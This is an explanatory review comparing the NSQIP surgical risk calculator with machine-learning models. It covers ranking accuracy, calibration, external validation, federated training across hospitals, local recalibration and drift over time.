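Large comparisons with the NSQIP calculator are rare, partly because researchers have to enter each patient's data by hand. Ren and colleagues compared the newest MySurgeryRisk model with its earlier versions rather than with the calculator, even though clinicians in their design sessions had said it was the tool they used most.

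Outside researchers can rarely make these comparisons themselves. Of the 190 studies Dong and colleagues examined, 180 used private data and 118 used data from a single centre. None used a public dataset made specifically for surgery, so different teams have no shared set of patients on which to test their tools.

Halving the width of the Pittsburgh confidence interval would take about four times as many patients, or roughly 3,600, and someone would have to type each patient's answers into the calculator. Hospitals in the NSQIP registry may have an easier way, because their reviewers already record most of the answers and the outcomes. If the college calculated those patients' risks in bulk, a hospital could compare the results with a learned model's predictions for the same patients without retyping the answers.

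## Does the gain come from the algorithm or from the data?

The gain seems to come mostly from the data, at least for information that can be entered on a form. When researchers give logistic regression and a machine-learning method the same variables, the AUROCs usually differ by 0.03 or less, and regression sometimes has the higher one. Adding new information can raise the AUROC by more than that, but much of the information researchers have tested becomes available only after the operation starts.

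Most direct comparisons between learned models and manual calculators can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the data. For example, the Pittsburgh model beat the NSQIP calculator by 0.048, but it used a different formula and about 3,000 more inputs. To find out which mattered, researchers can change the algorithm and the inputs one at a time.

### Both tests on the same patients

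In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*, Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on data from 35,702 adults who had non-emergency surgery under general anaesthetic at three Nippon Medical School hospitals in Japan. The models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital, need an unplanned reoperation, need prolonged ventilation, start dialysis or develop an infection within 30 days. About 11% of patients had at least one of these outcomes, and most of them had an infection.

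The team compared logistic regression with two versions of boosted trees, XGBoost and LightGBM. They first gave each method 36 inputs from before surgery, including the ASA class, blood tests, medicines and the type of procedure. They then added seven more: the length of the operation, the amounts of three transfused blood products, the fluid balance, and the patient's heart rate and blood pressure six hours after surgery. They trained the models on data from two hospitals and tested them on the third, repeating this until they had tested on each hospital.

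| Method | AUROC with 36 inputs from before surgery | AUROC with the 7 later inputs added |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| XGBoost | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| LightGBM | 0.788 | 0.813 |

Switching algorithms changed the AUROC by at most 0.007. Adding the seven later inputs raised it by about 0.025 with every method, so regression with those inputs beat both tree-based models without them. The later inputs helped even more in predicting complications other than infection, raising LightGBM's AUROC from 0.781 to 0.839.

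The fuller model doesn't help a surgeon and patient decide whether to operate, because nobody knows before surgery how much blood the patient will need or what her heart rate will be that evening. A surgeon could enter guesses, but the AUROC would probably be lower than the 0.81 obtained with measured values. The later inputs may also reflect problems that have already begun. For example, an operation often runs long because something has gone wrong. Nishino and colleagues suggest using the fuller model after surgery to choose which patients staff should reassess first.

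*Are machine learning models superior to logistic regression models*, the study of deaths after hip fracture surgery, found a similar pattern in NSQIP registry data. The researchers built models using data from operations between 2011 and 2017 and tested them on 47,276 patients from 2018 to 2020.

| Version of the model | Regression AUROC | Tree-based AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before surgery, 10 inputs | 0.748 | 0.751 |
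| Before surgery, full version | 0.756 | 0.772 |
| After surgery, 11 inputs | 0.817 | 0.838 |
| After surgery, full version | 0.829 | 0.865 |

Adding information from during and after surgery improved performance by 0.07 to 0.09, while using tree-based models instead of regression improved it by 0.003 to 0.036. The difference between tree-based models and regression was largest in the full version for use after surgery, but the two models used different inputs there. The regression model had 27, and the tree-based model seems to have had more than 40. In the short versions, which had equal numbers of inputs, the difference was 0.003 before surgery and 0.021 after it.

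The full regression model for use after surgery also includes readmission as an input. Only patients who have left hospital alive can be readmitted, so even a doctor on the ward the morning after surgery could not use that version as tested.

### The same inputs in larger registries

The American College of Surgeons compared regression with boosted trees when it considered changing the NSQIP calculator's formula. In *American College of Surgeons NSQIP Risk Calculator Accuracy*, Liu, Ko and colleagues (2023) trained both on about five million operations from the registry, holding back a fifth for testing. The average AUROC across 13 complications was 0.830 for the trees and 0.825 for regression.

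The difference in calibration was clearer. The team used the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which groups patients by predicted risk and compares the predicted and actual numbers of complications in each group. Regression had statistically significant errors for all 13 complications, and the trees for only four. Cohen and colleagues point out that even trivial errors can be statistically significant on this test when the sample is large, and these models were tested on about a million patients. But both methods were tested on the same patients, so the difference still favours the trees.

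*Simple models match complex AI in surgery risk* (Yesil, 2026) describes a September 2026 benchmark that used more inputs and newer algorithms. Researchers trained several kinds of model on 4,995,670 operations from 2018 to 2022 and tested them on 963,565 from 2024, giving every model the same 69 preoperative variables. The test set is exactly the size of NSQIP's 2024 research file, so the data almost certainly came from that registry.

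The FT-Transformer, a neural network that adapts the design behind language models to tables of data, had the best AUROCs, ranging from 0.755 to 0.955 across four outcomes. Logistic regression's AUROCs were 0.010 to 0.030 lower. A simpler neural network did about as well as the FT-Transformer. Models that used a language model to turn each case into a list of numbers scored 0.736 to 0.945, no better than the models that worked directly from the table.

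Regression trailed the machine-learning models by two to six times as much as it did in the college's test. This may be because a flexible method can find more combinations among 69 variables than among about 20. The two studies also tested different algorithms and outcomes, so the extra variables may not fully explain the difference.

For weight-loss surgery, trees had no consistent advantage over regression. In *Practical Limits of Preoperative Registry-based Risk Prediction After Bariatric Surgery*, Monshizadeh, Rezvani and colleagues (2026) studied 702,614 patients in a US registry, using 30 inputs from before surgery. They trained regression and XGBoost on operations from 2020 to 2022 and tested them on operations from 2023. XGBoost's AUROCs were mostly between 0.58 and 0.62, and regression's averaged about 0.60. For readmission after a sleeve gastrectomy, which removes part of the stomach,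 the two methods had the same Brier score, 0.0221, and both were well calibrated.

These patients are hard to rank by risk because they are so alike. About 98% had one of two operations, and 99.4% were independent in daily life. The inputs included four laboratory values that the NSQIP calculator lacks, so adding data does not guarantee a good prediction either. A staple-line leak, for instance, may depend on details of the surgery that are not recorded beforehand. Monshizadeh and colleagues conclude that better prediction will probably need richer data from around the time of surgery. Their results fit that view, though the study tested only two algorithms and did not add such data.

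A much smaller study from Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland also favoured regression. *Machine Learning for Risk Prediction in Colorectal Surgery* (Xu, Deslarzes and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 1,381 patients to compare regression with a single decision tree, two kinds of boosted trees and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates patients with and without an outcome. Regression had the highest F1 score for six of the seven outcomes, with AUROCs from 0.638 for getting out of bed enough on the second day to 0.891 for major complications. The support vector machine had the highest F1 score for the seventh, slow recovery of bowel function.

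This study is weak evidence about predicting risk before surgery. Each model used only four to nine inputs, and one of them was always the patient's weight change by the second day after the operation. The team excluded the 31% of patients who were missing that value. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the inputs may be results of an early complication rather than warnings of one. The article also gives inconsistent AUROCs for kidney problems, 0.93 in the abstract and 0.807 in the results table.

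*Before Sepsis Strikes* (2026), a systematic review of models that predict sepsis after major abdominal surgery, also found that no algorithm was consistently better than the rest.

### Why regression does well with a short list

A short list of inputs usually contains facts that experts already know are important, and some of those facts summarise many others. An anaesthetist who assigns ASA class III has already weighed the patient's illnesses together. The NSQIP calculator's risk score for each procedure likewise condenses thousands of codes into one number. People and earlier calculations have therefore combined much of the information before the formula runs.

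Developers can also add curved relationships to a regression model by hand. Very thin and very heavy patients may both be at higher risk than those in between, and a single coefficient for body mass index can't capture that. The 2013 NSQIP calculator therefore divided body mass index into six classes, each with its own coefficient.

Logistic regression multiplies the odds for each risk factor, so an illness already adds more percentage points of risk when the operation is more dangerous. Tree-based models have an advantage only when the combined risk differs from what multiplying the odds would give.

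Even then, the advantage may not appear in the AUROC. In this invented example, breathlessness and lung surgery are each mildly risky, but together they are very dangerous. The last column shows the predictions of a logistic regression fitted to these 10,000 patients without a term for the combination.

| Patients | Number | Actual death rate | Regression's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7,900 | 1% | 0.9% |
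| Breathless only | 1,000 | 2% | 2.5% |
| Lung surgery only | 1,000 | 2% | 2.5% |
| Both | 100 | 12% | 6.7% |

Boosted trees could learn the true 12%. But regression already ranks the groups correctly, so both methods have an AUROC of 0.60, and the trees improve only the predicted percentages. A similar effect may explain why the college found a tiny difference in AUROC and a larger one in calibration.

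Small numbers of deaths also favour regression. A regression model with 20 inputs has a few dozen weights to estimate, whereas boosted trees are built from a huge number of possible splits and can fit coincidences in the data. *Predicting in-hospital mortality after cardiac surgery using machine learning*, a 2026 study of 9,956 patients, had only 163 deaths in its training data. On later patients, regression had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.856 for a random forest and 0.831 for XGBoost. Only the gap between regression and XGBoost was statistically significant, and it was borderline. The study is therefore weak evidence that regression is better, but it suggests that the more complex methods did not improve the predictions.

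### One calculator for every operation, or one for each?

Cohen and colleagues compared calculators made for one operation with a universal calculator, using boosted trees for both. Only the training patients and the inputs differed, so the comparison also tests the effect of the data.

On average, the separate calculators did no better than the universal one, even with extra inputs for their operation, but the average hides some variation. These are the AUROCs for complications as a whole:

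| Operation | Universal | Separate, same inputs | Separate, extra inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel removal | 0.714 | 0.713 | 0.721 |
| Whipple operation on the pancreas | 0.578 | 0.576 | 0.623 |
| Thyroid removal | 0.667 | 0.661 | 0.682 |
| Open repair of an aortic aneurysm | 0.657 | 0.649 | 0.676 |
| Removal of the womb or fibroids | 0.626 | 0.630 | 0.636 |

Training on a single operation without adding inputs did little to improve predictions. Adding inputs helped in every row, most of all in pancreatic surgery, where the new inputs included the gland's texture. For other outcomes, the loss from training on fewer patients cancelled out such gains. The universal calculator's lead over separate calculators with the same inputs tended to be larger for operations with fewer cases.

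Some of the extra inputs are not available before surgery. For bowel cancer they include the tumour stage that a pathologist determines afterwards, and for thyroid surgery, whether staff checked the patient's calcium level after the operation. A surgeon using a separate calculator before surgery would have to leave these blank, so the figures in the last column are probably too optimistic for that use.

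GO SOAR, a calculator for gynaecological cancer surgery, may be an exception to Cohen and colleagues' finding. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Apelian, 2026) reports a test on 416 patients who were not in GO SOAR's training data. With specificity set at 90%, GO SOAR had higher sensitivity than SORT, POSSUM, P-POSSUM and the NSQIP calculator. It uses logistic regression, so a newer algorithm can't explain its lead. But its two versions identified 57.1% and 42.9% of the patients who died, which would fit four and three out of only seven deaths. The confidence interval for the full version's AUROC runs from 0.570 to 0.935, so that version could be anywhere from barely useful to excellent at predicting death.

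### Where trees and neural networks should do better

Flexible methods can improve predictions more when nobody can choose a short list of predictors in advance. Health records contain thousands of diagnosis and medicine codes, and each applies to few patients. Ordinary regression would need a separate weight for every code, many of them estimated from a handful of cases. Tree-based models can leave out most codes and use helpful combinations of the rest.

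A long list of codes doesn't always require tree-based models, though, because lasso regression, which Duke's Pythia used, can also discard inputs. Adding more inputs of the same kind doesn't always help either. MySurgeryRisk gained little when its developers more than doubled its inputs, and a UCLA team cut its list by almost half. The type of information seems to matter more than the number of inputs. When Kwun and colleagues removed past diagnoses from their models, none of the algorithms they used still outperformed the RCRI.

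Neural networks may gain from the order of events, such as the rise in the invented bowel cancer patient's creatinine. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) tested this in cancer patients generally, not in surgery. A transformer processed each patient's laboratory results in sequence, while regression and XGBoost received the same results as a table. The transformer's AUROC was 0.11 higher for myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone marrow disorders, and 0.04 higher for death. It was no better than regression for kidney disease, although a rising creatinine might seem most useful there.

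*A Reproducible Post-Valve-Replacement EHR Cohort for Comparative AI Studies* (2026) had similarly mixed results in predicting which patients would have to return to intensive care after heart valve surgery. A transformer given measurements in time order did significantly better than one given only summaries, which suggests that the order contains useful information. But its lead over XGBoost, which was also given summaries, was not statistically significant.

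When the data are free text or raw signals, the algorithm's contribution can't be fully separated from the data's. Clinical notes improved predictions in several studies, but a person or program first has to turn the words into numbers. Electrocardiograms also need processing. A standard ten-second recording with 12 leads, sampled 500 times a second, consists of 60,000 voltage readings. No single reading means much, so regression can't use them directly. A doctor can enter a few findings from the tracing, such as an irregular rhythm, but this loses the rest of the signal.

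A neural network can learn from the full shape of an electrocardiogram tracing. In Technology Networks' *AI Predicts Complications From Surgery Better Than Doctors*, Robert Stevens of Johns Hopkins Medicine says that an ordinary electrocardiogram contains information about a patient's outlook that people can't see and only machine learning can extract. If he is right, the gain requires both the data and the algorithm, so it makes little sense to credit only one.

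Newer algorithms may also improve predictions from ordinary tables. *Precision vs recall in surgical AI* (2026) tested TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tables, on six tasks with data from two medical centres. TabPFN had the highest sensitivity of any method when the sample was large and more than 40% of patients had the outcome. Its calibration became noticeably worse when fewer than 20% of patients had the outcome, and most complications that surgical calculators predict are far rarer than that. According to the study, TabPFN can't yet fully replace the established methods.

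### How much a small gain in AUROC is worth

Yesil concludes from the September benchmark that hospitals have no financial or operational reason to use transformers on standard registry data. That conclusion may be too strong, because a small difference in AUROC can affect many patients in a health system that performs a lot of surgery.

Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 patients will have a complication, and a hospital group sets its cut-off so that 10% of the others receive a false alarm. If risk scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, a tool with an AUROC of 0.80 flags about 46% of the patients who will have a complication, and one with an AUROC of 0.83 flags about 53%. The gap of 0.03, the largest in the benchmark, would therefore mean roughly 130 more patients correctly flagged, with no more false alarms. The college's gap, from 0.825 to 0.830, would mean only about 20 more.

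Patients can also move between risk groups when the AUROC doesn't change. In the lung surgery example, regression predicted a 6.7% risk for the 100 breathless patients, so a hospital with a 10% cut-off would flag none of them. It would flag all of them if it used trees that had learned their true risk of 12%.

A new algorithm can move patients into the wrong risk group as well as the right one, so the number who move doesn't show whether it is better. Net benefit is a fairer test because it counts both true and false alarms. Nishino and colleagues calculated it for risk cut-offs from 1% to 30% and found only small differences between regression and the two tree-based methods. Monshizadeh and colleagues found that either method had limited net benefit for predicting readmission after sleeve gastrectomy and no meaningful benefit for predicting leaks.

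## Are the predicted percentages right, and do they hold in other hospitals?

The NSQIP calculator's percentages are close to right on average across the hospitals that supply its data. In most published tests elsewhere, patients had more complications than it predicted, typically about one and a half times as many. Its predictions of death have sometimes been more accurate. Much less is known about machine-learning models, because most developers report how well a model ranks patients by risk but not whether its percentages are right.

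### Why a patient needs more than a rank

A hospital with five free intensive care beds needs to know which five patients are at highest risk, but a patient deciding about surgery needs to know their actual percentage risk. Scotton, Del Zotto and colleagues (2020), in *Is the ACS-NSQIP Risk Calculator Accurate in Predicting Adverse Postoperative Outcomes*, give the example of one patient with three times the risk of another. The two risks could be 2% and 6%, or 20% and 60%, and the correct ranking would be the same.

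Errors in the predicted percentage matter most when the choice about surgery is close. In the worked example, the woman with bowel cancer had a predicted 3.7% risk of death. If her true risk were 8%, she might still choose surgery, because the untreated cancer would probably kill her. Someone with a hernia that causes little trouble might decide against surgery at that risk.

### How the college checked its percentages

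The 2013 study of the NSQIP calculator reported Brier scores but did not examine calibration in detail. The American College of Surgeons did so in 2016, using data on 2,743,679 operations at 586 hospitals. According to Scotton and colleagues, the calculator slightly overestimated risk for the patients at lowest and highest risk and slightly underestimated it for those in the middle.

The college corrected this with splines, which are smooth curves that adjust each prediction. For example, if patients with a predicted risk of 10% had complications 11% of the time, the curve would change 10% to 11%. The college fitted the prediction formulas to 60% of the records, drew the curves from another 20%, and tested the result on the remaining 20%. After this correction, the pattern of errors disappeared.

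This is strong evidence that the percentages were right for the participating hospitals as a group. It is weaker evidence for any one hospital, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and years as the training patients. A calculator could predict too low a risk in half of the hospitals and too high a risk in the other half and still look perfect overall. The check tested the logistic regression formulas, which the college has since replaced with boosted trees.

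### Tests in other hospitals

Scotton and colleagues tested the calculator on 317 patients who had emergency abdominal surgery in Trieste, Italy, in 2018. It ranked the patients' risk of death well (AUROC 0.887), and the team concluded that it appears accurate in this setting. To assess calibration, they used Brier scores and treated any score below 0.25 as informative. That limit suits an outcome that affects half of patients, but only 9.2% of these patients died. Giving everyone a 9.2% risk would score about 0.083, so the calculator's score of 0.072 is only slightly better. The article doesn't compare the average predicted risk with the observed rate, so readers can't tell whether the percentages were right.

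*Do Publicly Available Risk Calculators Apply to Adult Spinal Deformity Surgery?* has the same weakness. It describes the calculator as well calibrated for nearly all outcomes because its Brier scores were low, but Brier scores tend to be low for rare complications. The calculator ranked patients poorly for most outcomes.

Studies that compared predicted and observed rates were less favourable. Hers, Van Schaik and colleagues (2021), in *Inaccurate Risk Assessment by the ACS NSQIP Risk Calculator in Aortic Surgery*, studied 234 patients who had planned repair of an aortic aneurysm at a Dutch university hospital. The calculator underestimated the risk of 11 of 13 outcomes. Its Brier score for complications as a whole was 0.301, worse than the 0.241 from giving every patient the hospital's average risk, which a surgeon would know only if the hospital tracked its complications.

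*Performance of the American College of Surgeons NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* (Vos, Russo and colleagues, 2020) found a smaller gap among 452 patients in New York who had their whole stomach removed because of cancer. The calculator predicted complications in 29% of patients, and 45% had them. It was still good at ranking patients by risk for some outcomes, including heart complications and discharge to a nursing or rehabilitation facility. In another study of stomach surgery, *Impact of preoperative risk factors on outcome after gastrectomy*, the calculator predicted serious complications in 21% of patients, and 21% had them.

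Some of the largest errors were in plastic surgery. *Hope for the best, but prepare for the worst* (Schulz, Kirsten and colleagues, 2024) studied 205 patients in Leipzig who had excess skin removed from the abdomen after major weight loss. The calculator predicted that 1.6% would return to the operating theatre, and 18.8% did. It has no field for major weight loss, which raises the risk of this operation. In Hannover, *Predictive value of the American college of surgeons “surgical risk calculator”* (Bucher, Tamulevicius and colleagues, 2025) found that the calculator predicted outcomes well in only one of 16 subgroups of patients having breast reconstruction or body contouring.

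The most recent test, *Single-Center External Validation and Calibration of the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* (Ergin, Ergin and colleagues, 2026), applied the current version, 4.0.4, to 198 patients who had emergency surgery for bowel cancer in Istanbul between 2020 and 2024. The calculator predicted 24.3 deaths, and 25 patients died. But pneumonia, heart complications and wound infections were each more than three times as common as predicted.

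| Study | Operation | Outcome | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hers and colleagues | Aortic aneurysm repair | Any complication | 14.1% | 40.6% |
| Hers and colleagues | Aortic aneurysm repair | Death | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Vos and colleagues | Removal of the stomach | Any complication | 29% | 45% |
| Schulz and colleagues | Skin removal after weight loss | Serious complication | 4.5% | 20.0% |
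| Ergin and colleagues | Emergency bowel cancer surgery | Pneumonia | 7.3% | 25.3% |
| Ergin and colleagues | Emergency bowel cancer surgery | Death | 12.2% | 12.6% |

Part of the gap in Istanbul may come from how the hospital counted complications. The team used doctors' diagnoses from routine care without checking them against the registry's criteria. For example, the calculator counts only heart attack and cardiac arrest as heart complications, but doctors may have recorded milder problems too. Recording a death doesn't require such judgement, which may be why observed deaths matched the prediction. That match is uncertain, though, because with only 25 deaths the true ratio of observed to predicted deaths could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.52.

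The calculator also predicted that 28.1% of the Istanbul patients would go to a nursing or rehabilitation facility, but only 2.0% did. The difference probably reflects what care is available in Istanbul after discharge rather than how well the patients recovered.

### GO SOAR and gynaecological cancer

Some teams have built calculators for one kind of surgery because general calculators performed poorly. One of these, GO SOAR, was trained on data from 1,811 women who had gynaecological cancer surgery. When tested on 416 other women, both versions of the calculator had an AUROC of about 0.70 for any complication. With specificity set at 90%, each version flagged just under a third of the women who had a complication.

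GO SOAR was more sensitive than the general calculators, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Apelian says the results are compatible with the tools ranking patients about equally well. The study therefore gives little reason to switch tools yet. *Predictive Models of Morbidity and Mortality in Gynaecological Cancer Surgery*, a systematic review, reports that general tools often rank gynaecological cancer patients less well than surgical patients as a whole, so a specialised calculator may still prove better in a larger test.

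### Are the outside tests fair?

The college has argued that many outside tests are poorly designed to judge the calculator. *An Examination of American College of Surgeons NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator Accuracy* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) identifies three problems: small samples, patients who are too alike, and data from too few hospitals. In simulations, each of these could make the calculator appear to fail.

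Small samples make results less certain, but they can't explain the largest gaps between predicted and actual rates. The predictions in the Dutch study imply that about 33 patients would have complications, but 95 did. Chance would rarely move the count by more than about ten. The same study gives much weaker evidence that the predictions for deaths were too low, since about three were expected and seven occurred.

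Testing a tool on patients with similar risks lowers its AUROC, but it doesn't explain why the average predicted percentage is too low. Even if all the Dutch hospital's patients had had exactly the same risk, a well-calibrated tool would still have predicted the right number of complications.

The argument about too few hospitals is stronger. A referral centre that takes unusually complex cases may have more complications than the average hospital, even if its surgeons are excellent. The college designed the calculator to give general information, not figures for a particular hospital, so the predicted percentages could be right nationally and wrong for that centre's patients. That error matters to a patient having surgery there, whether or not it reflects a flaw in the calculator.

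Cohen and colleagues also consider it irrelevant that models with extra, operation-specific inputs can do better, because the calculator is meant to work across many kinds of surgery. That is a fair defence of its design, but a surgeon who performs only one kind of operation would still want to know which tool is more accurate.

Some outside studies have serious flaws. Schulz and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.78 for a model that gives every patient the average risk of a complication. Because 26.3% of patients had a complication, that score should be about 0.19. The gap between predicted and observed rates in Leipzig is still valid because it doesn't depend on the Brier scores.

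A wrong or overly broad procedure code could also cause errors. Hers and colleagues suspect that a single code could not describe aneurysm repairs done in two sessions. *Retroperitoneal sarcoma perioperative risk stratification* (2020) tested a similar idea for tumours at the back of the abdomen. The calculator predicted outcomes poorly with codes for removing the tumour, and no better with codes for the organs removed with it.

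### The overall picture for manual tools

Outside tests of the NSQIP calculator have usually found more complications than predicted, whereas about half should find fewer if hospitals simply varied around the national average. For the Welsh health service, Wale, Ayres and colleagues reviewed 118 studies of 12 tools in *Preoperative risk prediction tools that predict morbidity risk in adults undergoing surgery* (June 2025). They collected 21 ratios of observed to predicted complications for the NSQIP calculator. Sixteen were above 1.1, three were below 0.9, and two were in between. The median was 1.55, the same as the ratio in the New York stomach study.

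This could mean the calculator underestimates complications in most hospitals. But specialist centres are probably more likely to run such studies, research teams may count complications more broadly than the registry does, and studies that find a tool fails are easier to publish. The review can't separate these explanations, partly because Wale and colleagues did not assess the studies' quality.

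The median AUROC for complications was 0.60, which is poor by the review's standards. The median was 0.92 in the three studies that mixed different kinds of surgery and 0.50 in the six orthopaedic ones. This fits the college's point about similar patients, although the AUROC was only 0.55 in one of those three mixed studies.

The overall median is also a little too low, because 12 of the 50 AUROCs behind it come from two studies of hip and knee operations, where they ranged from 0.45 to 0.58. Without those 12, the median would be about 0.64, still far below the 0.816 that the college reported in 2013 for all surgery.

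No other manual tool was clearly better than the NSQIP calculator. The review rates P-POSSUM and the ASA class as poor at predicting complications and the RCRI as fair. The RCRI's rating is based mainly on heart complications in mixed groups of patients, who are easier to rank by risk. In two studies that compared the RCRI with the NSQIP calculator directly, the calculator ranked patients about as well or better. A third study, in vascular surgery, compared only the predicted percentages. Patients had 1.60 times as many heart complications as the calculator predicted and 2.23 times as many as the RCRI predicted.

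The review found only two studies of SORT and no studies of two other tools that Welsh hospitals use. It concludes that no tool predicts complications adequately in every specialty, and suggests that hospitals may need different tools for different operations, or a combination of tools.

### Why learned models are hard to move

The NSQIP calculator uses the same inputs at every hospital. A record-based model instead learns from the data one hospital stores, which can differ from another hospital's data even when the patients are alike. One hospital may add a diagnosis code for every long-term illness, while another codes only the main ones. A hospital that rarely measures creatinine after surgery will also find less kidney injury. Patients also differ between hospitals, so a trauma centre will have a very different death rate from a hospital that mostly replaces knees.

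*Federated Learning with Multi-Partner OneFlorida+ Consortium Data for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* (Ren, Vemuri and colleagues, 2026) shows how large these differences can be. The study used records of 494,163 operations at five Florida health care institutions between 2012 and 2023. In the training data, acute kidney injury followed 10% of operations at Partner 3, 1% at Partner 4 and 15% at Partner 6. Partner 4's patients were slightly older on average, so age doesn't explain its low rate. It may perform safer operations, but some of the difference probably comes from testing and record-keeping.

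The team trained a separate neural network at each of these three institutions and tested it at all three. They also trained one model across all three by federated learning, a method that keeps patient records where they are:

1. A central server sends the same starting model to each institution.
2. Each institution trains the model on its own patients.
3. The institutions send back the changes to the model's internal weights, but no patient records.
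4. The server combines the changes and sends out the new version, and the cycle repeats.

Simple averaging can work badly when institutions differ this much, because each one pulls the model towards its own patients. The best of the neural network methods, called SCAFFOLD, corrects for that pull. These were the AUROCs for kidney injury:

| Model | Tested at Partner 3 | Tested at Partner 4 | Tested at Partner 6 |
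|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at Partner 3 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Trained at Partner 4 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Trained at Partner 6 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Federated (SCAFFOLD) | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Partner 4's model was excellent at its own institution but not much better than guessing at the others. The federated model did about as well at each institution as the model trained there. It also matched or outperformed a model trained on pooled records in most comparisons, which suggests hospitals can get most of the benefit of sharing data without moving it.

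The results were more mixed at the two institutions that supplied no training data. The federated model's AUROC for kidney injury was 0.73 there, compared with 0.78 for Partner 3's own model and 0.82 for a federated version of boosted trees. Its AUROC for death was 0.97, but there were only 11 deaths in the 13,738 operations. The team simulated the federation with data that OneFlorida had already collected, so the study did not test the practical problems of running one across separate hospital systems.

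Ren and colleagues did not report calibration, and federated training may not make the predicted percentages accurate at every hospital. In the training data, 15% of operations at Partner 3 led to intensive care, compared with 2% at Partner 4. A shared model can predict the right average at both only if its inputs explain the difference. If part of the difference comes from local policy on who gets an intensive care bed, the model's percentages could be too low at one institution and too high at the other, even if it ranks patients well at both.

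### What developers report

Most of the machine-learning studies that Dong and colleagues reviewed did not report calibration. They also argue that reliance on private, single-hospital data limits external validation. Their search ended in June 2023, so newer studies may do better.

The lack of calibration results is more worrying because 45 of the studies changed the mix of patients in the training data, usually by copying patients who had the outcome or creating artificial ones. They did this because a model can score well on a rare outcome by predicting that nobody will have it. Suppose 1% of patients die, and the developers add copies until deaths make up half of the training data. The model then learns that the average risk is 50%, and its percentages will be far too high unless the developers correct them afterwards. The AUROC doesn't reveal this error because it measures only how well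 the model ranks patients, and the ranking may be as good as before.

### Correcting the percentages locally

A hospital can often improve a tool's percentages without building a new one. Suppose a tool predicts an average risk of death of 4% for a hospital's patients, but only 2% die. The simplest correction lowers every patient's log-odds by the same amount:

shift = log-odds of 2% − log-odds of 4% = −3.89 − (−3.18) = −0.71

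A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has log-odds of −1.39. Subtracting 0.71 gives −2.10, which converts back to about 11%.

| Original prediction | After the shift |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% |
| 4% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 32.9% |

The shift roughly halves the low risks but takes only about a third off a 50% risk. It leaves the ranking unchanged.

This is an approximation because the conversion from log-odds to percentages is curved, so the new average will not be exactly 2%. For example, if 10% of the patients had predictions of 20% and the rest had about 2.2%, the corrected average would be 2.08%. Statistical software can find the exact shift. A single shift also assumes that the tool is wrong in the same direction for everyone. If its predictions are too high for healthy patients and too low for sick ones, the hospital needs a curve like the college's splines. The method also needs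 a tool that gives probabilities, so it would not work with UCLA's score, for instance.

A small hospital may not have enough deaths to do this reliably. If the 2% comes from 20 deaths among 1,000 patients, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 3.1%. The corrected risk for the patient with a 20% prediction could then be from about 7% to 16%. For a rare outcome, a hospital may need to combine several years of data, during which the risk may have changed.

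### Change over time

Even a well-calibrated tool can become inaccurate as surgery, patients or record-keeping change. In the Florida data, for example, Partner 3's intensive care admissions rose from 15% of operations in the training period to 25% in the later test period, and its ventilator use rose from 6% to 12%. The death rate stayed at about 2%.

A model that kept predicting the earlier average would have predicted about 6,100 intensive care admissions among the later operations, but there were 10,469. The death rate was steady, so the patients were probably not much sicker, and a change in admission policy or coding may be a better explanation. In that case, the model's inputs might not reflect the change. Ren and colleagues suggest updating the federated model at individual institutions with newer local data when its performance drops.

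The NSQIP calculator can also become outdated. The latest data that ACS lists are from 2020. If surgery has become safer since then and the April 2026 update did not reflect this, the predicted percentages will now be slightly too high.

The calculator's inputs have also changed. Ergin and colleagues list oxygen support among the inputs for version 4.0.4, but not breathlessness, which earlier versions included. Tests of those earlier versions therefore may not apply to the current one.

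### Accuracy by race, sex, age and earlier care

A tool's predictions can be accurate on average across a hospital's patients but wrong for a group of them. Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk of death for 800 patients with long medical records and a 2% risk for 200 patients with short ones. That amounts to 44 predicted deaths, and 44 patients die. But 10 of those deaths are among the 200 patients with short records, for whom the model predicted only four. To find such errors, researchers have to compare predicted and observed death rates separately for each group.

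The main manual tools do not use race. It is not among the inputs that Ergin and colleagues entered into the current NSQIP calculator, and it is not part of the RCRI, SORT or the ASA class. Two patients with identical answers therefore get the same percentage whatever their race, but that percentage may not be equally accurate for both. If people in one group are less likely to have had their heart disease diagnosed, for example, more of their "no" answers will be wrong, and the calculator will underestimate their risk.

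The Florida models use demographic details and insurance type, but Ren and colleagues do not say in the federated study whether race is an input, and they do not report accuracy by race, ethnicity or sex. Such results would be especially useful because 44% of Partner 4's training patients were Hispanic, compared with 5% at Partner 3 and 1% at Partner 6. The federated model ranked Partner 4's patients very well overall, but that doesn't show whether it did equally well for Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients.

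The NSQIP calculator uses sex as an input, but the outside tests described above don't include separate results for men and women. GO SOAR included only women having one group of operations, so its results can't show whether the general calculators are less accurate for women than for men.

There is more evidence on age, but it is inconsistent. *Predictive validity of the ACS-NSQIP surgical risk calculator in geriatric patients* studied 242 older people who had lower back surgery. The calculator predicted that 13.7% would have complications, but 43.8% did. *External Validation of the American College of Surgeons Surgical Risk Calculator* studied 471 older people having general surgery in Greece and found the calculator valuable for predicting serious complications and death.

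Neither result shows that age itself affects the calculator's accuracy, which would require a comparison with younger patients from the same hospitals. In the back surgery study, patients stayed in hospital for an average of 19.9 days, while the calculator predicted 5.7. This difference suggests that the hospital cared for patients very differently from the US hospitals in the registry, and a longer stay gives staff more time to notice and record complications.

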